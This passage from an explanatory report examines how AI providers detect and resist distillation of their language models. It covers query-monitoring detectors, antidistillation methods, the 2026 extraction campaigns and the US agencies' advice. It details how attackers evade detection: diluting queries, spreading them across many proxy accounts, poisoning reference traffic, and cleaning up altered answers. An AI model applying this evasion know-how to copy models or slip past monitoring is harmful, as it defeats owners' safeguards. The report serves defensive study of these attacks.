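To compare the detectors fairly, Liu, Guo and Dong gave them all the same sentence encoder, the same windows of 1,500 queries and thresholds set from honest traffic. They also let PRADA and SEAT flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. This change raised SEAT's average detection rate from 34% to 78%, since extraction traffic can be more varied than honest traffic as well as more repetitive.

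Each of the fourteen tests paired one source of attack queries with one source of honest queries. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, or text derived from Wikipedia. The honest queries included film reviews, news items, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions from chatbot users. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairs. It includes a fourth detector, Mahalanobis, which measures how far each query lies from the center of honest traffic.

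| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD is the best of these for triggering a resource-intensive response. Mahalanobis caught more windows at a 5% share, but it flagged one honest window in seven. MMD has fewer false positives partly because it averages 20 comparisons, but even with one comparison it flagged fewer honest windows than the other three.

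The detector also needs little computation. Testing 300 windows took 396 seconds, including encoding the queries, or about a thousandth of a second per query. In the formula d + f·s, the detector's computation d is therefore tiny compared with the computation needed to generate an answer with a large model.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. MMD caught every window of templated questions, even at a 5% share. Those attackers sent the same kind of reading-comprehension questions as the honest users, so the detector must have been responding to the template, which an attacker could vary or drop. When attackers sent Wikipedia text to services whose customers asked reading-comprehension questions, MMD caught only 4% of windows at a 5% share and 51% to 61% at a 10% share. The honest questions in those tests were also written about Wikipedia articles,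 which probably explains the lower detection rates.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested two attackers who knew about the detector and chose queries that looked more like honest traffic. Both were copying a model that judges whether a film review is positive. At a 5% share, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70% for one attacker and to 78% for the other. At 10% and above, MMD still caught every window. The surrogates' accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task and two ways of choosing queries. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that a stronger attacker might paraphrase queries or choose from a larger pool.

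Poisoning the honest reference traffic is a more serious threat. An owner who keeps the reference up to date will add recent queries to it, including any extraction queries the detector missed. The next table shows what happened when Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into the reference.

| Attack queries in the reference | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
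|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If 5% of the reference traffic is attack queries, a window containing 5% attack queries matches the reference and passes, while a window of honest traffic looks abnormal because it contains none. An escalating defense would then act against most customers and let the attacker through. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping a trusted, frozen reference alongside the current one, although a frozen reference goes out of date.

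### Generated queries and natural ones

An October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues had much less favorable results. Liu and one of the coauthors, Dong, also wrote the June paper on the MMD detector. With windows of 50 queries, MMD flagged all of QEDKS's generated traffic but none of SeqKD's, which was mostly real chatbot prompts. SEAT's results were the same, except that it flagged one of the 20 SeqKD windows.

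The two papers' findings are compatible because MMD measures the difference between two sources of text, and the sources differed much more in the June tests, where every attacker's queries differed from the customers' in subject, style or format. QEDKS's questions also differ from ordinary traffic, while most of SeqKD's do not.

The smaller windows are a lesser part of the explanation. By the square rule above, a pure attack window of 50 queries should be about as visible as an 18% attack share in a window of 1,500, which MMD would nearly always have caught in the June tests. But only a fifth of the queries in SeqKD's pool were test-style questions in mathematics, science and similar subjects. If honest traffic looked like the rest, a window of 50 SeqKD queries would be about as visible as a 4% attack share in a window of 1,500. Larger windows might therefore have revealed SeqKD, but only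 if its test-style questions stood out as clearly as the attack queries in June.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the MMD detector week by week on real chatbot conversations, with simulated campaigns of 50 accounts sending about 1,640 queries a week. The detector caught 60% of campaigns using generated mathematics questions, 32% of those using generated programming questions, and 1% of those using random real prompts.

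False alarms were also far more common. Khilar set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%, or about one every nine weeks. Liu, Guo and Dong took their reference and their honest test windows from the same dataset, so the two should have had the same mix of topics. Real users change what they ask about from week to week, which also affects MMD.

Khilar gives a limit that applies to any detector using only the queries. Suppose that a share π of honest weeks contain a group of users whose queries are statistically identical to the campaign's. A detector that raises false alarms in at most a share α of honest weeks can then catch campaigns at a rate of at most

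α / π

If an honest group indistinguishable from an extraction campaign appears in one of every ten campaign-free weeks, a detector with a 1% weekly false alarm rate can catch at most 10% of campaigns. To catch more, it would have to flag those honest groups more than 10% of the time, which would push its false alarm rate above 1%.

In another test, Khilar simulated an honest group of this kind, a customer running a public mathematics benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts. A different detector, which Khilar designed to stay close to its intended false alarm rate, flagged the customer in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real distillation. The anonymous Hacker News poster who blamed automated benchmarks for an accusation of distillation described much the same situation.

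Imitating honest users can reduce what an attacker gains from extraction. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured its improvement on grade-school mathematics problems. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign, because the attacker ran short of prompts that were both useful and natural. However, this small model began with almost no mathematical skill. Another model that already had the skill and mainly needed to learn the answer format improved just as much with natural-looking prompts.

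### Acting on a flagged window

A flagged window may contain queries from many accounts, and the flag applies to all of them. At a 10% attack share, a window of 1,500 queries holds 150 from the attacker and 1,350 from honest users. If the owner responded with antidistillation, altering every answer to make it less useful for training, nine out of ten altered answers would go to honest users. At a 5% share, 19 out of 20 would. The 0.3% false positive rate doesn't include these users because it is measured per window, and these windows were correctly flagged.

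The owner can avoid this problem by giving each account its own window, but an account that sends 20 queries a day would take 75 days to fill a window of 1,500. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which would fill less than half of one window.

Smaller windows work well against an attacker who doesn't hide attack queries among ordinary ones. Using windows of 100 queries, Liu, Guo and Dong still caught nearly all windows in which at least half the queries were attacks. When only 10% of the queries were attacks, they caught just 4.8% of these windows, compared with 93.6% of windows of 1,500 queries. An owner might therefore use small windows for single accounts, to act quickly on crude attacks, and large pooled windows to look for diluted ones.

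An attacker can defeat even small windows by spreading queries thinly enough. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA on a digit classifier with a minimum of 50 queries per client. It flagged 46% of one attacker's 2,500 queries, but none when the attacker divided them among 400 clients, because each client sent only six or seven, well below the minimum. Pooling all clients raised the rate to 83%. When the attacker then mixed in 99% honest traffic, PRADA flagged 99.3% of the attack queries, but only about 1% of its flags were correct. Since attack queries were 1% of the traffic, PRADA must have flagged nearly everything. If those flags had triggered a strong measure, the owner would have been running an always-on defense in addition to the detector.

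Attack traffic is even more diluted on large services. Fifty attacking accounts among 100,000 are 0.05% of the total. If they also sent 0.05% of the queries, the square rule implies that MMD would need a window of about 15 million queries to match the 59% detection rate it achieved at a 5% share. Ordinary changes in what people ask would probably hide the attack long before the window reached that size. Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate when attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less.

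Detection delay is a problem even when the detector works, because the attacker keeps every answer they receive while the detector is still collecting queries. In the October benchmark, attackers were normally limited to 1,000 queries, so a detector that needed 1,500 from one account would not have raised an alarm until the attack was over.

The first answers an attacker collects can be the most valuable. In Khilar's experiments, a small model that lacked mathematical skill gained 15.9 percentage points from 10,000 queries. The best detectors typically caught the campaign at the end of its first week, when the attacker had sent about 1,640 queries and the model had already gained 8.8 points. A stricter rule, which kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took three weeks, by which time the model had gained 12.7 points. A model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from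 its first 100 queries and nothing more from the next 800, so a detector that needs a window of 1,500 queries would have been too late to prevent the gain.

A pooled alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to look for the accounts responsible. Khilar's own detector searches for groups of accounts whose queries shift in the same direction. When it raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. The owner could apply a severe measure to the flagged accounts with some confidence, but the campaign's other accounts would keep collecting answers.

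Timing may help to find the others. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studies the software that decides which account sends each request. If eight programs share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and the total stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this as

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of each account's variance

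R is about 1 for unrelated users and lower for accounts that take turns. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, timing measures ranked the rest well above most unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, for several common kinds of software.

An attacker can escape detection by giving each program its own account. This does not slow the attacker when the limits on each account are loose, but tight limits cut the attacker's speed to between 55% and 61% of its original level. A company that spreads one job over several accounts leaves the same traces as an extraction campaign, so the model's owner still has to find out what the accounts are for.

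## Making text answers less useful for training

Once a detector flags an account, the model's owner has to decide how to answer its queries. The owner of an image classifier can distort the probabilities it returns, but a chatbot returns only text, which has to stay correct and readable in case the customer is honest. Antidistillation methods try to produce text that still helps a reader but is less useful for training a surrogate.

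Most of these defenses alter the reasoning trace, which holds much of the training value. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model trained on only questions and final answers solved about 3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model solved 52% to 55% when trained on reasoning from commercial models.

### Antidistillation sampling

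A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would do about equally well. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to favor the tokens that would most harm a surrogate.

The owner doesn't know which surrogate the attacker will train, so the owner uses a small public model as a stand-in. Ideally, the owner would train the stand-in on each candidate token for one small step and measure how much worse the stand-in became at a task such as mathematics. That is far too slow, because the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens and each would need its own training step and test.

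Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the stand-in's weights θ most increases its errors on the task. For very small steps, the harm done by training on a token w is proportional to

harm(w) = g · ∇log p(w; θ)

The second factor is the direction in which training on w would push the weights. The product is large when the two directions agree. Because it is symmetrical, the owner can also calculate it the other way round, by shifting the weights slightly along g and seeing how much likelier w becomes:

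harm(w) ≈ [log p(w; θ + εg) − log p(w; θ − εg)] / 2ε

A token therefore scores high if a stand-in slightly worse at mathematics would be more likely to write it. The owner calculates g once and saves the two shifted copies of the stand-in. Running each copy once then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The victim then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_victim(w) / τ + λ × harm(w))

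where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose τ is 1, the victim gives "so", "then" and "now" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and λ × harm is −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The new probabilities are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Any of the three words would read naturally, but the victim now most often picks the one it originally liked least. If λ is too high, the same formula can promote words that make no sense. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 150 times likelier when λ × harm is 5.

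In one experiment, the undefended victim answered 72% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the surrogate reached 52%. The sampling cut the surrogate's accuracy to as little as 40% while lowering the victim's by 4%. When Savani and colleagues raised the temperature until the victim lost the same 4%, the surrogate stayed at about 52%. The stand-in was a Qwen model and the surrogate a Llama model, so the owner's stand-in doesn't have to match the attacker's model.

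The extra computation, which Savani and colleagues call minimal, depends on the sizes of the models. Their victim had 7 billion weights and their stand-in 3 billion, so running two copies of the stand-in for every token nearly doubles the arithmetic. With models of those sizes, Allouah and colleagues measured 2.9 times the normal generation time on GSM8K and 3.9 times on MATH, a harder problem set. The relative overhead should be much smaller for a victim with hundreds of billions of weights, if such a small stand-in still works.

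The owner also has to retune the strength, λ, for each stand-in. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-weight stand-in with one half the size and left λ unchanged, the victim's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. Roughly halving λ brought it back to 82%.

### What a reader would receive

Accuracy can stay high even when answer quality drops. Savani and colleagues let the victim model write its reasoning and then prompted it for a final answer, so a trace that rambled or repeated itself could still count as correct. Kolter, one of Savani's coauthors, gave a 2025 talk, *Antidistillation Sampling*, whose published summary mentions a moderate reduction in output quality. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defenses should also measure whether the traces remain fluent and usable.

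In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) found a more than moderate reduction in answer quality. They applied the sampling to a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, at the best compromise setting they could find. About 10% of the answers got stuck in a loop, and 19% never reached a final answer. In one answer, the model correctly worked out that a pair of shoes cost $41, then started again, contradicted itself and never stopped. Both honest customers and attackers would notice this at once.

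### Less expensive alterations

Trace rewriting changes the answer after the victim model has written it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes two versions. In one, a language model follows instructions to make the reasoning less useful for training. In the other, the owner changes individual tokens in the finished text to maximize a stand-in model's errors.

According to Allouah and colleagues, the developers of trace rewriting report that it cut a surrogate's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the victim's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. When Allouah and colleagues examined the developers' public data, they found that the rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, which left the surrogate almost no reasoning to learn from. The rewritten traces would satisfy a customer who wanted only the answer, but not one who wanted to check the working. An owner could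 get much the same effect by hiding the trace.

The computation needed for rewriting depends on the length of the new trace. Allouah and colleagues say the method needs very little computation, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay say a separate rewriting model adds substantial computation and delay. Both may be right, since writing two words takes far less computation than rewriting a full page. In either case, rewriting can't start until the original answer is complete, so the customer has to wait.

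Allouah and colleagues propose a simpler defense, called product of experts, which blends the victim's probabilities with a weaker stand-in's:

new probability ∝ (victim's probability)^(1 − γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

The defense makes a token less likely when the victim gives it a much higher probability than the stand-in does, on the theory that such tokens carry knowledge a surrogate lacks. In an invented example, the victim gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the stand-in gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With γ at 0.65, the setting used for GSM8K, the blended probabilities are 0.24 and 0.76, so the second token becomes the more likely one. The victim still solved 81.6% of the GSM8K problems at this setting, down from 87.2%.

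The blend needs only one run of the stand-in per token and no gradients. Generation took 1.6 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 2.3 times as long on MATH. Allouah and colleagues had a Claude model grade how easily a reader could check each step in the traces. The blended traces received more high scores than those from antidistillation sampling and stayed closer to the undefended ones. A person who graded 30 of the traces without knowing which defense had produced them mostly agreed with the model.

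Stylistic corruption needs no stand-in at all. Ngo and Chattopadhyay make the victim reason in one of four odd styles:

- *Scratchpad* is informal thinking aloud.
- *Distractor* begins with an unrelated problem.
- *Dead-end* tries a wrong method before the right one.
- *Jargon* buries simple steps in technical vocabulary. In one answer, the number of diapers a child needs each day became "the diurnal exchange of substrate".

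To prepare a style, the owner has the victim answer 200 questions normally and then in that style. At each layer of the network, the owner averages the victim's internal activations over both sets of answers and takes the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction v. When the victim writes for a suspect, the system changes the activation x at two chosen layers to

x + α‖x‖v

Each push was 3% to 10% of the activation's size (a strength α of 0.03 to 0.10). A secret key and details of the request determine the style, so it is hard for an attacker to predict. Because the change happens inside the network, a customer cannot easily turn it off with instructions in the prompt.

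Ngo and Chattopadhyay timed the methods on 20 GSM8K problems and checked a larger set of answers for faults.

| | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | Stylistic corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 21.5 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 247 | 512 | 314 |
| Total time for 20 answers | 200 s | 719 s | 236 s |
| Answers stuck in a loop | – | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Answers that never reached a conclusion | – | 19.5% | 1.0% |

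Stylistic corruption added 18% to the total time, mostly because its answers were longer. On vLLM, a faster serving software, it caused no measurable slowdown in the victim model. Antidistillation sampling could not run on vLLM, so an owner might need separate machines for suspects.

The protection was modest too. On GSM8K, a mixture of the four styles lowered three surrogates' accuracy by about 9% to 11% and the strongest surrogate's by 6% to 7%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

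### Results that vary with the attack

These figures come from a few models and mostly from mathematics. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues was broader, with six public datasets and a much larger victim, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. It covered the defenses antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and DOGe, which retrains the victim's last layer to make its text harder to learn from. The attacks were SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, which also uses comparisons between the surrogate's answers and the victim's. The table gives the surrogate's average accuracy after 1,000 queries, with every answer altered.

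| Attack | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS surrogate's score by 3.5 points and SeqKD's by less than one, but did not lower SODA's. Trace rewriting lowered all three scores, each by less than a point. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error.

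The benchmark may understate what the defenses can do. A thousand answers are a small training set for a surrogate that already has 7 billion trained weights, so the surrogate may not have improved much even without a defense. Even so, an owner could not have predicted from the original papers that the choice of attack would matter this much.

Attackers can also adapt to the altered answers. On GSM8K, Allouah and colleagues compared surrogates trained on the answers in the ordinary way with surrogates whose training accounted for how useful each answer was. Neither kind sent extra queries.

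| Defense | Victim accuracy | Ordinary surrogate | Adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered an ordinary surrogate's accuracy by 23 points and the victim's by 5. An adaptive surrogate lost only about 5 points, roughly the same as the victim. Product of experts did slightly better than sampling in this comparison and needed about a third of the extra computation. Results on MATH were similar. With either defense, the ordinary surrogate scored 9% and the adaptive one 13%, compared with 15% with no defense.

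Allouah and colleagues regard these losses as a lower bound on what an attacker can recover, because they deliberately allowed only a simple kind of adaptation. Stylistic corruption has a similar weakness. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that it survived light paraphrasing, but they concede that an attacker can remove most of the protection by paying for a capable model to clean up the text.

### After reinforcement learning

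In most of these tests, the attacker stops training the surrogate once it has learned from the victim's answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capable attacker would continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. AI companies commonly use the two methods in sequence. The victim's answers may not need to be very good if they enable the surrogate to find correct solutions some of the time, because reinforcement learning then makes it find them more reliably.

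Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at several strengths, labeling each by how much it reduced the victim's own performance. The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy on three mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Surrogate trained on | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the victim's answers | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
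| Unaltered answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered answers, victim 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered answers, victim 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Altered answers, victim 86% worse | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

The defense initially lowered the Qwen surrogate's score by 3 points at the 10% setting and by 7 points at the 30% setting, but both losses disappeared after reinforcement learning. Only the most extreme setting still hurt the surrogate, and that setting also made the victim model almost useless.

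The Qwen result is weaker evidence against the defense than it looks, because a surrogate that had never seen the victim's answers reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone. Extraction therefore added almost nothing to the average, and the defense had little to prevent. Minerva, one of the three tests, provides the best evidence because extraction did help there. The surrogate's final score on Minerva was 36.9% without the victim's answers, 39.4% with unaltered answers, and 39.2% to 39.3% with answers altered at the two milder settings.

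The Llama surrogate gave the opposite result. Its deficit grew during reinforcement learning, from 1.4 points to 5.6 at the 10% setting. At both settings it finished below a surrogate that had never used the victim's answers, so the attacker would have done better without copying the model. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered answers may simply have been worse to learn from, and they accept that the defense can sometimes work. Both surrogates were small and their results conflict, so they don't show how a large one would behave.

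Javaheri and colleagues also tested the protection companies already use, showing customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. In tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, surrogates that learned from the summaries and final answers did about as well on the harder tests, after reinforcement learning, as surrogates that learned from the full traces. They conclude that a defense is probably ineffective if its output contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the reasoning. They trained surrogates of at most 3 billion weights, and only on mathematics. They told the companies about the results before publishing them.

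### Altering answers only on suspicion

Applying these measures only to suspects avoids most of the extra computation. If an owner flags 1.2% of requests, as in the earlier example with a 1% base rate, the GSM8K generation times imply that antidistillation sampling would add about 2.3% to the average time to generate an answer, compared with 193% if it ran on every request. Product of experts would add 0.8% and stylistic corruption 0.2%. These differences are small enough that the owner can choose the method that protects best.

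The average loss of quality shrinks in the same way. In that example, the detector wrongly flags 3 in 1,000 honest requests, so a defense that lowers the victim model's accuracy by 5 points would lower it by 0.015 points on average for honest users. The customers who sent the wrongly flagged requests would still bear all of that loss.

Escalation does not make the altered answers any harder to learn from. The adaptive surrogate reached 51.5% on GSM8K even though the defense had altered every answer. If the owner altered only some answers at the same strength, the attacker would get the rest unaltered and could expect to do at least as well.

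However, an owner who alters only suspects' answers can use a stronger setting. Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% loss in the victim model's performance too high for a commercial service. That is true if every customer is affected, but the loss might be acceptable for a small group of accounts that are probably copying the model, and the Llama results suggest that it could sometimes be worthwhile. The strongest settings make answers so bad that an attacker would soon notice and a wrongly flagged customer could not use them.

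None of these studies tested a system in which a working detector triggers altered answers. Liu and colleagues tested detectors and antidistillation in the same benchmark, but separately. Their results suggest that combining the MMD detector with antidistillation sampling would have helped against QEDKS, which the detector caught and which was the only attack the sampling clearly weakened. The detector missed SeqKD, so it would not have triggered the sampling, which would have had little effect anyway.

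Ngo and Chattopadhyay come closer to testing the combination. They designed stylistic corruption to be applied only to flagged users, assumed that a detector was available, and simulated its misses by altering only part of the surrogate's training data. With a quarter or half of the answers altered, the surrogate did about as well as with none altered. It did markedly worse only when they altered three-quarters or more.

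When Khilar's detector raised an alarm, it flagged at most 31% of the accounts in a campaign. If the accounts sent similar numbers of queries, altering only the flagged accounts' answers would leave at least 69% of the campaign's answers clean. Based on Ngo and Chattopadhyay's results, the surrogate would then be only slightly worse. Answers sent before the first flag would also be clean. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not simulate wrongly flagged customers.

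Ngo and Chattopadhyay also argue that altering answers is better than refusing them. Attackers who are refused or banned know that the owner has found them, and they can open new accounts. If the owner quietly sends them altered answers instead, they keep paying for data and discover only after training that it is poor. This works only if attackers don't notice the changes, which seems unlikely when answers take three times as long, run in loops or describe diapers as a substrate. *Hiding in Plain Sight* addresses this by altering only a few influential parts of each trace.

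Secrecy also makes a false positive worse. A customer whose account is closed knows it and can appeal. If the owner instead sends reasoning with dead ends and distractions without telling the customer, the customer may spend weeks looking for the fault in their own software, or may rely on a wrong step.

### Judging queries together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defense applied to single responses can work. If a researcher and an attacker ask for the same proof and the owner removes steps from it, both get a worse answer. If the owner only disguises the steps, the surrogate can still learn from them. They make an exception for narrow, dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks, where refusing to answer may be worth the inconvenience.

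They think it is more promising to judge related queries in batches, because a batch can reveal a purpose that no single query does. This could also stop attacks that antidistillation doesn't address. For instance, an attacker can have the victim model grade another model's answers and use the grades in reinforcement learning. Altering the victim's reasoning would not help, because the attacker needs only the grades. A batch-level detector might also catch automated searches for prompts that get around a model's safety rules, since these also take many queries.

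Javaheri and colleagues concede that the batch is hard to find. Attackers spread their queries over many accounts in different places, so the owner has to work out which queries belong together before judging them. They infer from the published reports that companies mostly identify campaigns in hindsight, and they leave the design of a real-time detector to future research. An owner who could identify a campaign early and with confidence would have less need for antidistillation, because refusing to answer leaves a surrogate nothing to learn from.

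## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 and the US agencies' advice

Most laboratory tests involve a single attacker with a fixed number of queries. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models on a much larger scale. By its count, they had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

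| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

An owner who looked only at volume would find MiniMax, with about four-fifths of the exchanges, but could easily miss DeepSeek, with less than 1%. Yet DeepSeek chose its requests well. Some had Claude imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces reasoning traces in bulk. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a variant in which the attacker also asks the model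 to explain its grading, and so collects the reasoning as well as the grades.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some confirmation from industry partners. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News the company had "high confidence" in the finding. Anthropic's announcement did not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

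Other American companies made similar accusations that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and hidden their access behind third-party routers. Google reported extraction attempts against its Gemini models. Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

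### Proxy networks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies reached it through commercial proxy services that resell access. A proxy service opens many accounts, on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and spreads its customers' requests among them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The same network mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers. In the laboratory, attackers who hid their queries among innocent ones had to send and pay for several times as many queries in total. A proxy's other customers supply and pay for the innocent queries, so this disguise costs the distiller almost nothing. It also makes responses to whole accounts poorly targeted. If a tenth of an account's requests are for distillation, banning the account or altering its answers will mostly affect people who are not copying anything,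 although they may be breaking the owner's terms by using the proxy.

When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new release is a difficult time for a detector that compares current traffic with past honest traffic, because honest customers are also trying the new model and their requests may look unusual.

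### What the agencies allege

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026. In a memo quoted by PC Gamer, the White House blamed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" on foreign entities based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that models built through such campaigns may not keep up as detection improves.

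On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

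None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered this as an inference and presented no direct evidence of state direction. Some of their details are hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI for free.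 These problems are a reason for caution about any single item, but they don't refute the general accusation, which fits what three American companies reported separately.

### Signals from accounts

The agencies gave AI companies three recommendations: improve detection, alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share intelligence.

The agencies' advice on detection relies less on query content than most published detectors do. The table combines signals from the advisory with signals that SecureWorld and Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, attribute to it. The right-hand column gives invented examples of honest customers who might trigger each signal.

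| Signal | Honest customer who might look the same |
|---|---|
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | A programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight |
| A new account that immediately reaches maximum usage | A company moving a finished product from another supplier |
| Activity around the clock with no idle periods | An automated help desk |
| One account used from many addresses and programs | A team sharing a login |
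| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | An insurer sorting claims |
| Several accounts with similar registration or payment details | Departments of one university |

These signals can reveal campaigns that query monitoring cannot detect. Khilar's limit on detection applies to detectors that examine only the queries, and two campaigns with identical queries may still differ in who pays for them and when they run. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

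Each of these signals is weak on its own. Paganini thinks the agencies are relying on combinations, which should be rarer among honest customers. If 1% of honest accounts showed one signal and 1% showed another, and the two were unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 would show both. But the signals are often related. For example, an automated help desk that has just switched suppliers would run around the clock, reach its maximum usage on the first day and ask about a single subject. Paganini warns that companies with many developers on shared accounts may be wrongly flagged.

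Attackers also try to remove the signals. The agencies describe third-party aggregators that automatically obscure who sent a request, and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". StepFun allegedly spread its sessions over pools of employee accounts, which helped it get around rate limits.

The companies also reduced their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. This makes per-query pricing a weaker deterrent, because a flat-rate subscriber pays nothing extra for another query until they reach the subscription's limit.

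### Sharing what each company sees

A campaign that uses several models and cloud platforms may look small on each one, so the agencies want model providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare their records. The potential gain is large because a tip can raise the base rate, the share of checked requests that are extraction. The invented detector from the start catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest ones. When 0.01% of requests are extraction, about 3% of its flags are correct. If a tip from another company let the owner run the same detector only on accounts where half the requests are extraction, 99.7% of its flags would be correct.

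If one company mistakenly tips off the others that a customer is a distiller, and they trust its judgment, the customer may lose access to every leading model at once. SecureWorld also points out that competing AI companies have no established way to share this much information, and that the agencies did not say who would convene the companies or what legal protection they would have.

### When attackers notice the response

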